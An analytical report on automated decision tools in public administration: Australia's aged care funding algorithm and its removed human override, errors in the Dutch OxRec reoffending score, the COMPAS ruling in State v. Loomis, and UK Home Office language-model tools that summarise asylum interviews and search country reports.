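The best way to build such a tool, the same article argues, is to assess a large number of people, record the care they receive and see how well they do. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with particular answers would need. The article also warns that errors in the 11 questionnaires compound. If each had a 5 per cent chance of misjudging someone, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be:

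1 − 0.95^11 = 0.43

Many of those mistakes would be too small to change the funding level, though, and some would cancel out. The calculation is a reason to test the final result against real cases, but it can't show how many people are on the wrong level.

### Why the government removed the override

The tool's developers first tested it in 2022, in a small trial overseen by Flinders University. Assessors interviewed actors playing older clients and could override the algorithm. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department, in its early guidance, promised assessors the same power in the real system.

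Two department officials, Julia Atkinson and Greg Pugh, told the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. When senators asked who had made the decision, Pugh said only that it was "made by government". The budget came out in May 2024, about 18 months before the change took effect. Many of those affected seem to have learned of the decision long after it was made. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, describes a last-minute rule change that shocked the sector.

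Pugh explained the reasons more fully. Under the old system, he said, people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20 to 25 per cent of approved packages were at level four, then the highest, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also said some people had been getting more than they needed, and cited $4 billion in unspent package funds.

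The regional gap is fairly good evidence that discretion was a problem. Regional differences in age and health are unlikely to explain a share more than twice the national one. If the assessors caused the gap, letting them depart from a standard made the system less equal, and removing that discretion prevented harmful overrides.

The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people also leave funding unspent when no local provider has the staff to help them. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, described the $4 billion as incorrectly allocated. But when critics raised a more recent underspend of $1.4 billion, Rae blamed providers' limited capacity, according to Head Topics' news summary *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

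Rae's main defence is that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as he told parliament in February 2026, because it relies on what assessors record. He has a point, since an assessor who listens well and asks follow-up questions will give the algorithm better answers. The same answers will then lead to the same funding in Perth and in Hobart, but a consistent rule can still give everyone with a certain illness too little.

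Senator David Pocock asked the officials what assessors were for if they could not override the tool. Atkinson replied that the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represented the person. This is an unusually strict form of constrained review, because the law itself forbids the assessor to depart from the result.

Some people who helped design the tool objected. Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Press reports describe her as an expert or an aged care consultant, but according to a reader's comment under HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), she joined the group because she had cared for a partner with dementia. She now receives home care and says her support has effectively shrunk. HelloCare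 also reports that some assessors resigned and that the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine called the tool "unsafe". Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

### Review requests and their results

Many articles cite a figure of 800, which is the number of formal requests for internal review, not the number of complaints. News reports and charities describe the number of complaints only loosely, such as the "hundreds of complaints and concerns" in MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). A separate measure is the number of requests for information and advocacy received by the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people in disputes over their care. Those requests rose by 50 per cent in three months.

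Officials gave the Senate hearing the first set of review figures, and Liao reports a later set from the department.

| | By about late March 2026 | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for review since 1 November 2025 | about 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decisions changed | 24 (13%) | 132 (22%) |

The 22 per cent understates how often reviewers changed a decision once they had considered its substance. Of the 606 finalised requests, reviewers changed the decision in 132 and upheld it in 92. Applicants withdrew another 215, 102 had no legal standing, and the published breakdown does not explain the remaining 65. Leaving out those 65, reviewers changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they either upheld or changed. A changed decision does not necessarily mean more money, and the figures do not separate cases where the answers in the file were wrong from cases where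 the answers were right but the result looked wrong.

There were 170 requests in all of 2024–25, or about 14 a month. The monthly rate then rose about tenfold, to roughly 140. Publicity may explain some of the increase, but such a large rise within months of a new system starting is a useful warning, and it came early enough for the government to act on it.

These figures are not enough to calculate an error rate. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At the same pace they would have completed about 117,000 in the seven months to early June, so fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. Inferring a tiny error rate from this would require assuming that everyone with a wrong result asked for a review and that reviewers judged every case correctly. Many people had reasons not to ask. A review could take up to 90 days, and families told reporters that they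 feared a reassessment would leave them with less, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). People may also not know why the algorithm chose their level. Anyone who received too much funding had no reason to complain, so the requests would reveal little about overfunding.

Providers' figures are just as hard to interpret. Adrian Morgan, who manages the Queensland provider Flexi Care, wrote that 37 per cent of its requests to raise a client's level were now unsuccessful, and that the tool recommended lower levels instead. He said virtually none had failed before November 2025. The change may mean the algorithm misses real decline in clients, but it also fits the government's view that the old assessors approved almost anything. Flexi Care also has a financial interest in higher levels, because it earns more when its clients have more to spend.

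### What the government changed in mid-2026

Complaints worked best when they showed a pattern. People with motor neurone disease can lose the ability to move, speak and swallow within months, but the priority algorithm repeatedly failed to treat their cases as urgent. On 3 June 2026, seven months after the launch, the government gave them a separate priority pathway. This corrected the system for one diagnosis, but people with other fast-moving illnesses still depended on the algorithm.

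Later that month the department made it possible to correct a finished assessment. Until then, if an assessor had entered a wrong answer, the older person had to request a formal review. Now the assessor can fix the answer and run the algorithm again. If the algorithm's two results differ, the assessor's manager decides which is more appropriate, but cannot set a third.

Health Minister Mark Butler also announced a three-month review of the tool by his department. The review did not cover human oversight, according to Egan (2026) in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, although this was the change most critics were asking for.

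In July the government announced an escalation pathway that lets assessors refer a complex case to the department if the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors still cannot replace the result themselves. Liao writes that they can change the inputs, but the algorithm still determines the final funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted to know how people could appeal. Kate Chaney, the independent MP who had criticised the outcome of the Robodebt investigation, objected in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the change covered only "clearly incorrect" cases.

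Even if assessors could fully override the system, there would still be too few places. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics. Without more places, an assessor who moves one person up the queue makes someone else wait longer. This gives the government a reason to want common rules on priority, but it does not make any particular ranking right.

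### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026. Critics worried at first that he would examine how the department handled complaints but not the algorithm. They had some reason to worry, since the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt had avoided the question of whether the scheme was lawful.

Anderson's 104-page report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Anderson said that officials had not understood important parts of the legal rules they had drawn up, and perhaps still did not, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also found that the department had not followed the Robodebt royal commission's two recommendations on explaining and monitoring automated decisions.

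The report addressed a long-running dispute over testing. The department defended its testing by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that Blair Comley, the department's secretary, had told senators it was hard to say whether the final algorithm was "97 per cent the same" as the tested one, but that each adjustment could be traced through the stages of validation. Even small adjustments can matter a great deal if they move the boundary between two funding levels,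 and the trials could not test what would happen once assessors could no longer override the tool.

Some faults lay outside the software. The department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This gap weakens Rae's defence, which depends on skilled assessors entering good answers. The department also did not make enough use of complaints to find faults in the system, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, whom the system had given a wait of ten to eleven months.

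Anderson's findings concern the law, the explanations and the supervision. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, which may eventually allow outsiders to check the results, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether they could use it to reproduce a person's classification.

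He made ten recommendations. The central one was to change the law so that the official who makes the decision can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to the escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

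### Bills to restore the override and regulate other systems

An ombudsman can only recommend, so restoring the override depends on parliament. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result. It would also require decision notices to explain how the department had used the tool, and would give a right to reassessment to everyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thinks the result was wrong. People who never asked for a review could use that right, if they knew about it. According to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

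The Senate committee examining Support at Home reached a similar view. Its interim report, published in late November 2026, made 19 recommendations, including changing the law immediately to allow assessors to override the result at the point of assessment. An assessor could then correct the result before it affected the person, which neither internal review nor the escalation pathway guarantees.

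Chaney's bill, which she introduced on 7 September 2026, would apply to the whole federal government. Agencies would have to tell people when they had used automation to make a decision and explain the reasons. Humans would have to oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them, and people would have a right to a quick review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would put into law the two royal commission recommendations that the government had accepted but not carried out. Chaney accepts that automation can process routine cases faster and more consistently than people can.

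The government is unlikely to support her bill because the Attorney-General's Department is working on its own framework, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*. The department finished a public consultation in January 2025 but had not announced a date for a draft law by November 2026, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

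That article covers *Computer Says No*, a report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian research body. The centre warned on 5 November that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Its eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent body with powers to investigate them. The centre also said that the aged care tool often underestimates people's needs. The review figures make this plausible but cannot confirm it. Regular audits could test the claim by having clinicians reassess a random sample of people, including those who had never complained.

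## Risk scores in criminal courts: an inspection in the Netherlands and a ruling in Wisconsin

Dutch probation officers have used a formula called OxRec to estimate how likely a suspect or convict is to offend again. Unlike the aged care assessors in Australia, they could disagree with the result. The software had miscalculated the risk since its introduction in 2018, and nobody noticed until inspectors examined the code in 2025. In the United States, Wisconsin's highest court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider a risk score even if its formula is secret, partly because they can disregard the score.

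### How the score reaches a judge

The Netherlands has three probation organisations. They advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service, for instance on whether addiction treatment or a ban on visiting certain places would reduce the risk of another offence. Their advice can also influence whether a suspect is held in custody before trial, as officials acknowledged in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing for the state secretary.

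The Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, its investigation of the service's algorithms, in February 2026. According to the report, an officer preparing the advice first collects information and works through a structured questionnaire on nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, money, addiction and attitude. The officer then enters 13 characteristics into OxRec, including age, sex, previous violence, income, drug misuse and a score for the neighbourhood.

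OxRec estimates the probability that the person will commit any new offence, which the inspectorate calls general reoffending, and the probability of a new violent offence, each within one year and within two. For general reoffending, a probability below 30 per cent counts as low risk, 30 to 50 per cent as medium and anything higher as high. For violent offences, the boundaries are 10 and 30 per cent. The software copies the result into the officer's report and immediately prompts the officer for a final judgment, which can differ from the score if the officer gives reasons. Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

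The service introduced OxRec to counter gut feelings. Officers often never find out whether the people they assessed offended again, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. The service also cites research suggesting that officers give better advice when they combine their own judgment with a formula.

### Three errors in the code

The inspectors compared the service's program with the formula that researchers at the University of Oxford had published. They found three errors, all present since 2018:

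- The program used the prisoners' formula for people who were not in prison, and the other formula for prisoners. This made the risk too high for non-prisoners and too low for prisoners.
- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they got the right formula by accident.
- For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

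Repairing only one of the first two errors would have been risky. If programmers had corrected only the swap, people with short prison terms would have started to get the wrong formula.

The drug error sounds small, and usually it was. OxRec is a Cox model, a type of regression in which each weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w. Drug misuse should therefore have multiplied the rate by e^0.571, or 1.77, but the program used e^0.512, or 1.67. Suppose a man would have a 19 per cent risk if he did not misuse drugs. Leaving aside the later Dutch adjustments, his risk with drug misuse is:

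correct weight: 1 − 0.81^1.77 = 31.1 per cent, medium

wrong weight: 1 − 0.81^1.67 = 29.7 per cent, low

The difference is less than two percentage points, but the word beside his name changes from "medium" to "low".

The service had also deliberately left out two characteristics from the Oxford formula. It dropped migration background because using it would have been discriminatory. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75 per cent of that characteristic's weight, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners in the original data who had such a background. It had no data on severe mental illness, so the program assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, and officers could not change that assumption. People with psychosis therefore got scores that were too low by the formula's own standard. The inspectorate accepted that there can be good reasons to drop a characteristic, but said the service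 should then have had all the weights recalculated.

### How accurate the formula was

Even when programmed correctly, OxRec worked less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden. A common measure of such formulas is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that, in a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the person who reoffended had the higher score. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in the original Swedish study and 0.68 in a test on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, so in roughly a third of the Dutch pairs the person who did not reoffend had the higher score. The inspectorate classes 0.75 as reasonable and 0.68 as limited.

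AUC measures only the ranking, while calibration measures whether the percentages are right. If predictions are well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent will reoffend. The Dutch test found that OxRec greatly overestimated the risk, so the developers multiplied every prediction by a constant factor to correct the average. This does not improve the ranking, because everyone's predicted risk changes by the same proportion. If the formula gives one man a risk of 40 per cent and another 20, halving both still leaves the first man's predicted risk at twice the second's, whether or not that ratio is accurate.

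The weights still came from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some time between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch officers also applied them to suspects who had not been convicted. The Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For example, having a job meant paid work in Sweden, but the Dutch service also counted volunteering and looking after children.

Unlike many agencies, the service could cite a scientific test of its tool, OxRec, from its own country. But that test assessed the published formula, before the service started using OxRec. Nobody measured the accuracy of the percentages that the faulty program later displayed.

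### What the 21 per cent measures

The inspectorate used a computer simulation to estimate how often the faults changed a person's risk category.

| Category shown by the program | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the correct formula | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

In this comparison, a "correct" score is the one the formula should have produced, regardless of whether the person later reoffended. For general reoffending, the underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2, but some errors exceeded 15 points.

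The percentages in the table appear to be shares of possible answers rather than of people. According to the annex on method, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and ran both versions of the formula on each. The annex mentions no weighting by how common a combination is. Many people have nevertheless read the table as a count of cases. In its own summary, the inspectorate says OxRec would have given a different category in about 21 per cent of "cases", and waarmaarraar.nl's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering* rounds this to nearly a quarter. It would be wrong to take 21 per cent of 43,500 and conclude that about 9,000 people a year got the wrong category.

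This may also affect the finding that the errors mostly made the risk look too low. Three of OxRec's four options for time in prison are six months or longer. If the simulation weights all four equally, three quarters of the simulated people served six months or more, and the swapped formula understated the risk for this group. The real caseload includes many suspects who may have served no time.

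Suppose, purely for illustration, that the score was too low for 19 per cent of long-serving prisoners and too high for 27 per cent of everyone else:

three quarters prisoners: 0.75 × 19 = 14% too low, 0.25 × 27 = 7% too high

one quarter prisoners: 0.25 × 19 = 5% too low, 0.75 × 27 = 20% too high

The first line is close to the inspectorate's results, and the second reverses their direction. They show that the table is not enough to determine whether OxRec more often endangered the public or wronged defendants, though the invented rates are not evidence of the real ones.

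The figures also combine the effect of the programming errors with that of leaving out migration background and severe mental illness. The state secretary for justice overlooked this in his letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), which attributes the whole 21 per cent to programming errors.

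### Why nobody noticed for seven years

If OxRec puts a man's risk of reoffending at 34 per cent when it should be 39, the officer sees nothing odd on her screen, and she cannot detect the mistake later from whether he reoffends.

She also lacked information she needed to review the score. The Oxford researchers had published all the weights, but the service's software did not display them, so she could not see which factors had raised a score. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the service also did not explain the formula well enough for officers to recognise the people for whom it was less reliable. An officer who knew that OxRec ignored psychosis, for example, could have taken it into account.

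Officers who did suspect that a result was wrong had been taught to doubt themselves. Their training material said that the algorithm supplemented their judgment and that they could depart from it. But a podcast from the service's training academy said that officers' own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin. If OxRec gave a low risk and an officer thought it was medium, the podcast said, she could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the boundary and adjust her professional judgment accordingly. OxRec was often off by much more than that, so an officer who followed this advice could have abandoned a correct conclusion.

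Officers agreed with OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases. That alone doesn't prove automation bias, because the officers and the formula used much of the same information and might have agreed anyway. Other evidence suggests the score had some influence. Some of the five officers who told the inspectors about their work said OxRec counted as much as their own estimate or tipped the balance when they were unsure. An earlier university study found that the score and the person's criminal record had the most influence on officers' final judgments, though it did not find OxRec decisive.

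Seeing the weights might not have made officers much more independent. For men suspected or convicted of sex offences, the service uses three other scoring tools that show the officer the points for every answer. The officers who use them train for about six months, and they agreed with the tools in 82 per cent of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec. The inspectors found no programming errors in these tools, so the higher agreement may be partly justified.

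Prosecutors and judges saw even less than the officer did, usually just a percentage and a category in a longer report. The inspectors found 97 published rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate. A judge or defence lawyer could in theory have looked up the formula and recalculated the score, but they would have needed all 13 answers, the Dutch adjustments and a reason to suspect an error in the calculation.

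The service was in the best position to find the faults, and working out a few cases by hand in 2018 would probably have revealed them. The inspectors found too few software tests, no regular accuracy checks and no single person or body responsible for the algorithms. Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate, quoted by waarmaarraar.nl, said the service lacked the expertise to use such tools responsibly.

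### The 2020 warning about neighbourhoods

Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had given the service a reason to look at OxRec again in 2020, when he argued in a Dutch law journal that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. Some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so a person's address can partly reveal the characteristic that the service had removed.

The service replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity, and the minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score measured social and economic status. Neither reply addresses Van Dijck's point, because a formula can treat people differently by ethnicity even when ethnicity is not one of its inputs.

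The service also tried to reassure critics by saying that the neighbourhood changed a person's score by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, both the neighbourhood score and income are likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them only if, among other strict conditions, they substantially improve the predictions. The inspectorate reasoned that a characteristic with so little effect probably doesn't, and concluded that the service was using both characteristics unlawfully.

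The service never measured whether OxRec produced worse results for people with a migration background, so this remains unknown. It changed nothing in the five years after Van Dijck's article, which makes this an ignored correction even if the effect turns out to be small. Van Dijck criticized the choice of characteristics, so acting on his criticism would not necessarily have exposed the programming errors. But a serious review of OxRec in 2020 would have been an obvious occasion to test the software.

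### The pause and the questions in parliament

The inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. It thought the service should fix the errors quickly or stop using OxRec for the time being, but the service warned that suspending the tool would seriously disrupt its work. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and kept using the tool until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its report.

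In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), members of parliament asked why this had taken so long. State secretary Van Bruggen, whose predecessor had written the February letter, replied that the service first had to make new working arrangements for a large number of staff. Officers did need some substitute for a mandatory step, but the one they got, a second opinion from a colleague, hardly seems to require seven months of preparation.

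Van Bruggen also said it was impossible to establish whether the errors had changed any advice or sentence. Probation advice always rests on human judgment, and nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have thought if she had seen a different number. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), another MP asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a harsher sentence because of the algorithm. The answer was that there were no known cases, which is to be expected if the effect on a sentence can't be established.

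The service could still do part of this work if it kept the answers that officers entered. It could run them through the corrected formula and list the people whose category would change. Officers or courts could then start with the cases in which the advice relied on the score. Van Bruggen did not announce any such review. The pause protects people who come before a court from now on, but nobody has reopened the earlier cases.

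Jessica Westerik, a director of the largest probation organisation, called the findings "confronting and valuable" in ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. The service wants to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software and an investigation of possible discrimination. Van Bruggen conceded to Coenradie that ignoring such characteristics can make the estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions. She promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. By late November there was no sign of that report or of OxRec's return.

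### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin case began with a drive-by shooting in 2013. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the corrections department gave the judge a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe. COMPAS put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned this risk, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision. He imposed six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

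Northpointe treated the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, that it judged him by the behaviour of a group, and that it improperly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2016. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and needs a chance to check it.
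2. Loomis could not see the weights, but he could check the answers that went into COMPAS, most of which concerned his criminal record, and dispute the resulting scores in court.
3. A score describes a group. But a judge also knows the facts about the individual defendant and can disagree with the score, so the sentence is still an individual one.
4. Judges can give a score its proper weight if they know its limits, so every sentencing report that includes one must carry written warnings.
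5. Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence and later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The score therefore did not violate Loomis's rights.

The court held that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. OxRec also takes sex into account. For violent reoffending, it subtracts 1.364 from a woman's score, which makes her predicted rate about a quarter of that of an otherwise identical man.

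The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. The warnings to the judge must state that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups, and that the makers of COMPAS designed it for decisions after sentencing. They must also state that nobody had yet tested it on a Wisconsin population and that some studies suggest it rates minority defendants too high.

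Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS. The judges had asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Testing the court's reasoning on the Dutch errors

The Dutch findings show what can go wrong with a score that officials and judges are free to reject. Above all, they weaken the idea that a defendant can protect himself by checking the answers. A Dutch prisoner could have confirmed all 13 of his answers and still have received the wrong percentage, because the mistake was in the calculation. The findings don't show that COMPAS had any programming errors.

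They also weaken the opposite argument, that Loomis would have been safe if he had been given the formula. OxRec's formula was public for seven years, and no defendant, lawyer or judge seems to have found the errors. A defendant needs either the program itself or an independent recalculation of his own score. Publication does make recalculation possible, which COMPAS's secrecy prevented. The inspectors used OxRec's published weights to find the faults.

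The written warnings would have been of limited use to a Dutch judge. They might have made the judge sceptical of the scores in general, but the swapped formulas raised some people's scores and lowered others'. A judge who discounted every high score would have helped a suspect whose score was wrongly high, but would not have questioned a dangerous prisoner's misleadingly low one. The warning about the lack of a local test would not have applied, because OxRec had been tested locally.

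The court's argument about a judge's other reasons is stronger, but it assumes those reasons are independent of the score. A Dutch judge who reads an OxRec category and then an officer's matching assessment may think he has two independent opinions, but the officer gave hers just after seeing the score, and some officers say they give the score equal weight. The criminal record and the seriousness of the crime, which Loomis's judge also cited, don't depend on the score.

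The weight the Wisconsin court gave to the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same is harder to defend. The Dutch government says that nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have advised without the faulty score. If so, a judge's later account of what he would have done without COMPAS is also weak evidence, however sincere. The judge had also named the risk score in court as one of his reasons, which supports Loomis's case. But appeal courts regularly uphold sentences that have enough other support, and the Wisconsin court was deciding the minimum the constitution requires, not the best way to use a risk score.

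### What an inspection can find and an appeal cannot

The Dutch inspectors read the source code and its version history, ran millions of combinations and listened to the training podcast. None of this required a defendant to suspect a mistake. An appeal court normally sees only one person's score and the evidence the two sides bring, and neither side in *Loomis* could explain the formula. Even if Loomis had obtained the code, his case alone would have shown little about how often COMPAS was wrong.

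The Wisconsin court could make binding rules, and its warnings and limits applied to every judge in the state who received a COMPAS score. The Dutch inspectorate could only recommend that the service stop using OxRec. An appeal can also change the sentence of the person who brings it, whereas the inspection gave nobody a new hearing. The inspectors chose not to examine how the scores had affected advice or sentences. That would have required reading case files, and even then, as with Loomis, the written reasons might not have been the real ones.

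The inspectors also did not compare officers' predictions with and without OxRec. The podcast's claim about the coin may be unfair to the officers, but the pause has left courts relying on judgments whose accuracy nobody has recently measured. Finding out whether OxRec improves those judgments takes an experiment like the one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a score from a different risk tool before trial.

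## Asylum and immigration tools: what released documents show

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has given its asylum caseworkers two language-model tools. One summarises interviews and the other answers questions about conditions in other countries. Its enforcement staff use a different program that applies fixed rules to suggest which migrants to deal with next. In each case an official makes the formal decision and can reject the software's output.

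No inspector has examined these tools the way Dutch inspectors examined OxRec. Most of the evidence comes from the Home Office's own evaluation, ministers' answers to parliament and documents that campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests. These sources are good evidence of how an agency designed a tool and what it told staff to do with it, but poor evidence of what staff do when they have a backlog. They also can't show how many people got the wrong decision.

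### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

A person who claims asylum in Britain gives an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker has to weigh it against the other evidence and official information about the person's country.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) turns the transcript into a short summary. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask it whether the police in a certain country protect women from violent relatives, and it finds and summarises the relevant passages in the Home Office's country reports. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full report before relying on the summary. Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

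Both tools write new text, so they can leave things out. For example, a man may say on page 31 of his interview that the police released him because his brother bribed an officer. If the summary has only "he was arrested and later released", a caseworker may conclude that the police had no real interest in him. The caseworker would have to read page 31 to discover the omission, because nothing in the summary is false.

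### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024, with some caseworkers using a tool and others working as before. It published the results in April 2025 in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
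| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The caseworkers reported their own times, and the Home Office chose their offices because they were available, not because they were typical.

Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Of the 26 caseworkers who received an approved summary and answered the survey, six (23 per cent) said they were not fully confident in it. Campaigners often quote that percentage, despite the small sample. Two of the 39 people surveyed about the search tool (5 per cent) said they were not confident in its accuracy.

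The Home Office concluded that neither tool seemed to make decisions better or worse. Its quality checkers sampled decisions from both groups and approved a similar proportion of each, but it did not publish the sample sizes. A small sample could easily miss a moderate effect, especially when so many decisions fall short. Only 52 per cent met the department's own standards in 2024, according to AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems, though nobody has blamed the tools for this.

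A more basic problem with the finding for the summary tool is that the pilot tested only summaries a specialist had already approved, so it can't show what happens when caseworkers also receive the other 9 per cent.

It is also unclear how the summaries saved time. The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing the transcript, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Sam Illingworth argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That seems a little too strong, because people read a long document faster when they already know the gist, and some caseworkers told the evaluators that they used the summary as a refresher. But the logs recorded only the minutes spent, so they don't show whether caseworkers read faster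 or skipped pages.

The summaries also had no page references, which the designers left out of the pilot to keep the technology simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some caseworkers said the summaries saved little time as a result.

### Whether anyone still checks the summaries

The search tool went to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025. The Home Office had planned to launch the summary tool in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), but it did not come into use until April.

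That month an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In a reply on 28 April, published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, confirmed that the tool had become operational on 27 April. He cited the rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence, routine quality checks on interviews and decisions, and an inbox for reporting errors in the search tool, with something similar planned for the summaries. He named no check on a summary before use. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, dated 20 April, he had described the specialists' review of every summary, but only as part of the pilot.

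Later disclosures confirm that the full check has ended. Specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026. During the pilot they seem to have examined well over 300, for a few dozen caseworkers.

Open Rights Group puts the 203 at 0.3 per cent of all the summaries produced in those months, but the Home Office has not published the total. The group assumed about 70,000 cases, which may be too many. Britain received about 82,100 asylum applications in 2025, according to ZurZeit's *Großbritannien*, a report in a partisan Austrian weekly. At that rate:

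four months of applications: 82,100 × 4 / 12 = about 27,400

share checked: 203 / 27,400 = 0.7 per cent

Either way, more than 99 per cent of the summaries probably went unchecked by a specialist.

Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45, or 22 per cent, failed. Illingworth doesn't explain the other 19. Specialists gave a second review to 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them, or 15 per cent of the 203, failed that review. The Electronic Immigration Network's report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' comparison of these results with the pilot's 9 per cent, which is lower than both rates.

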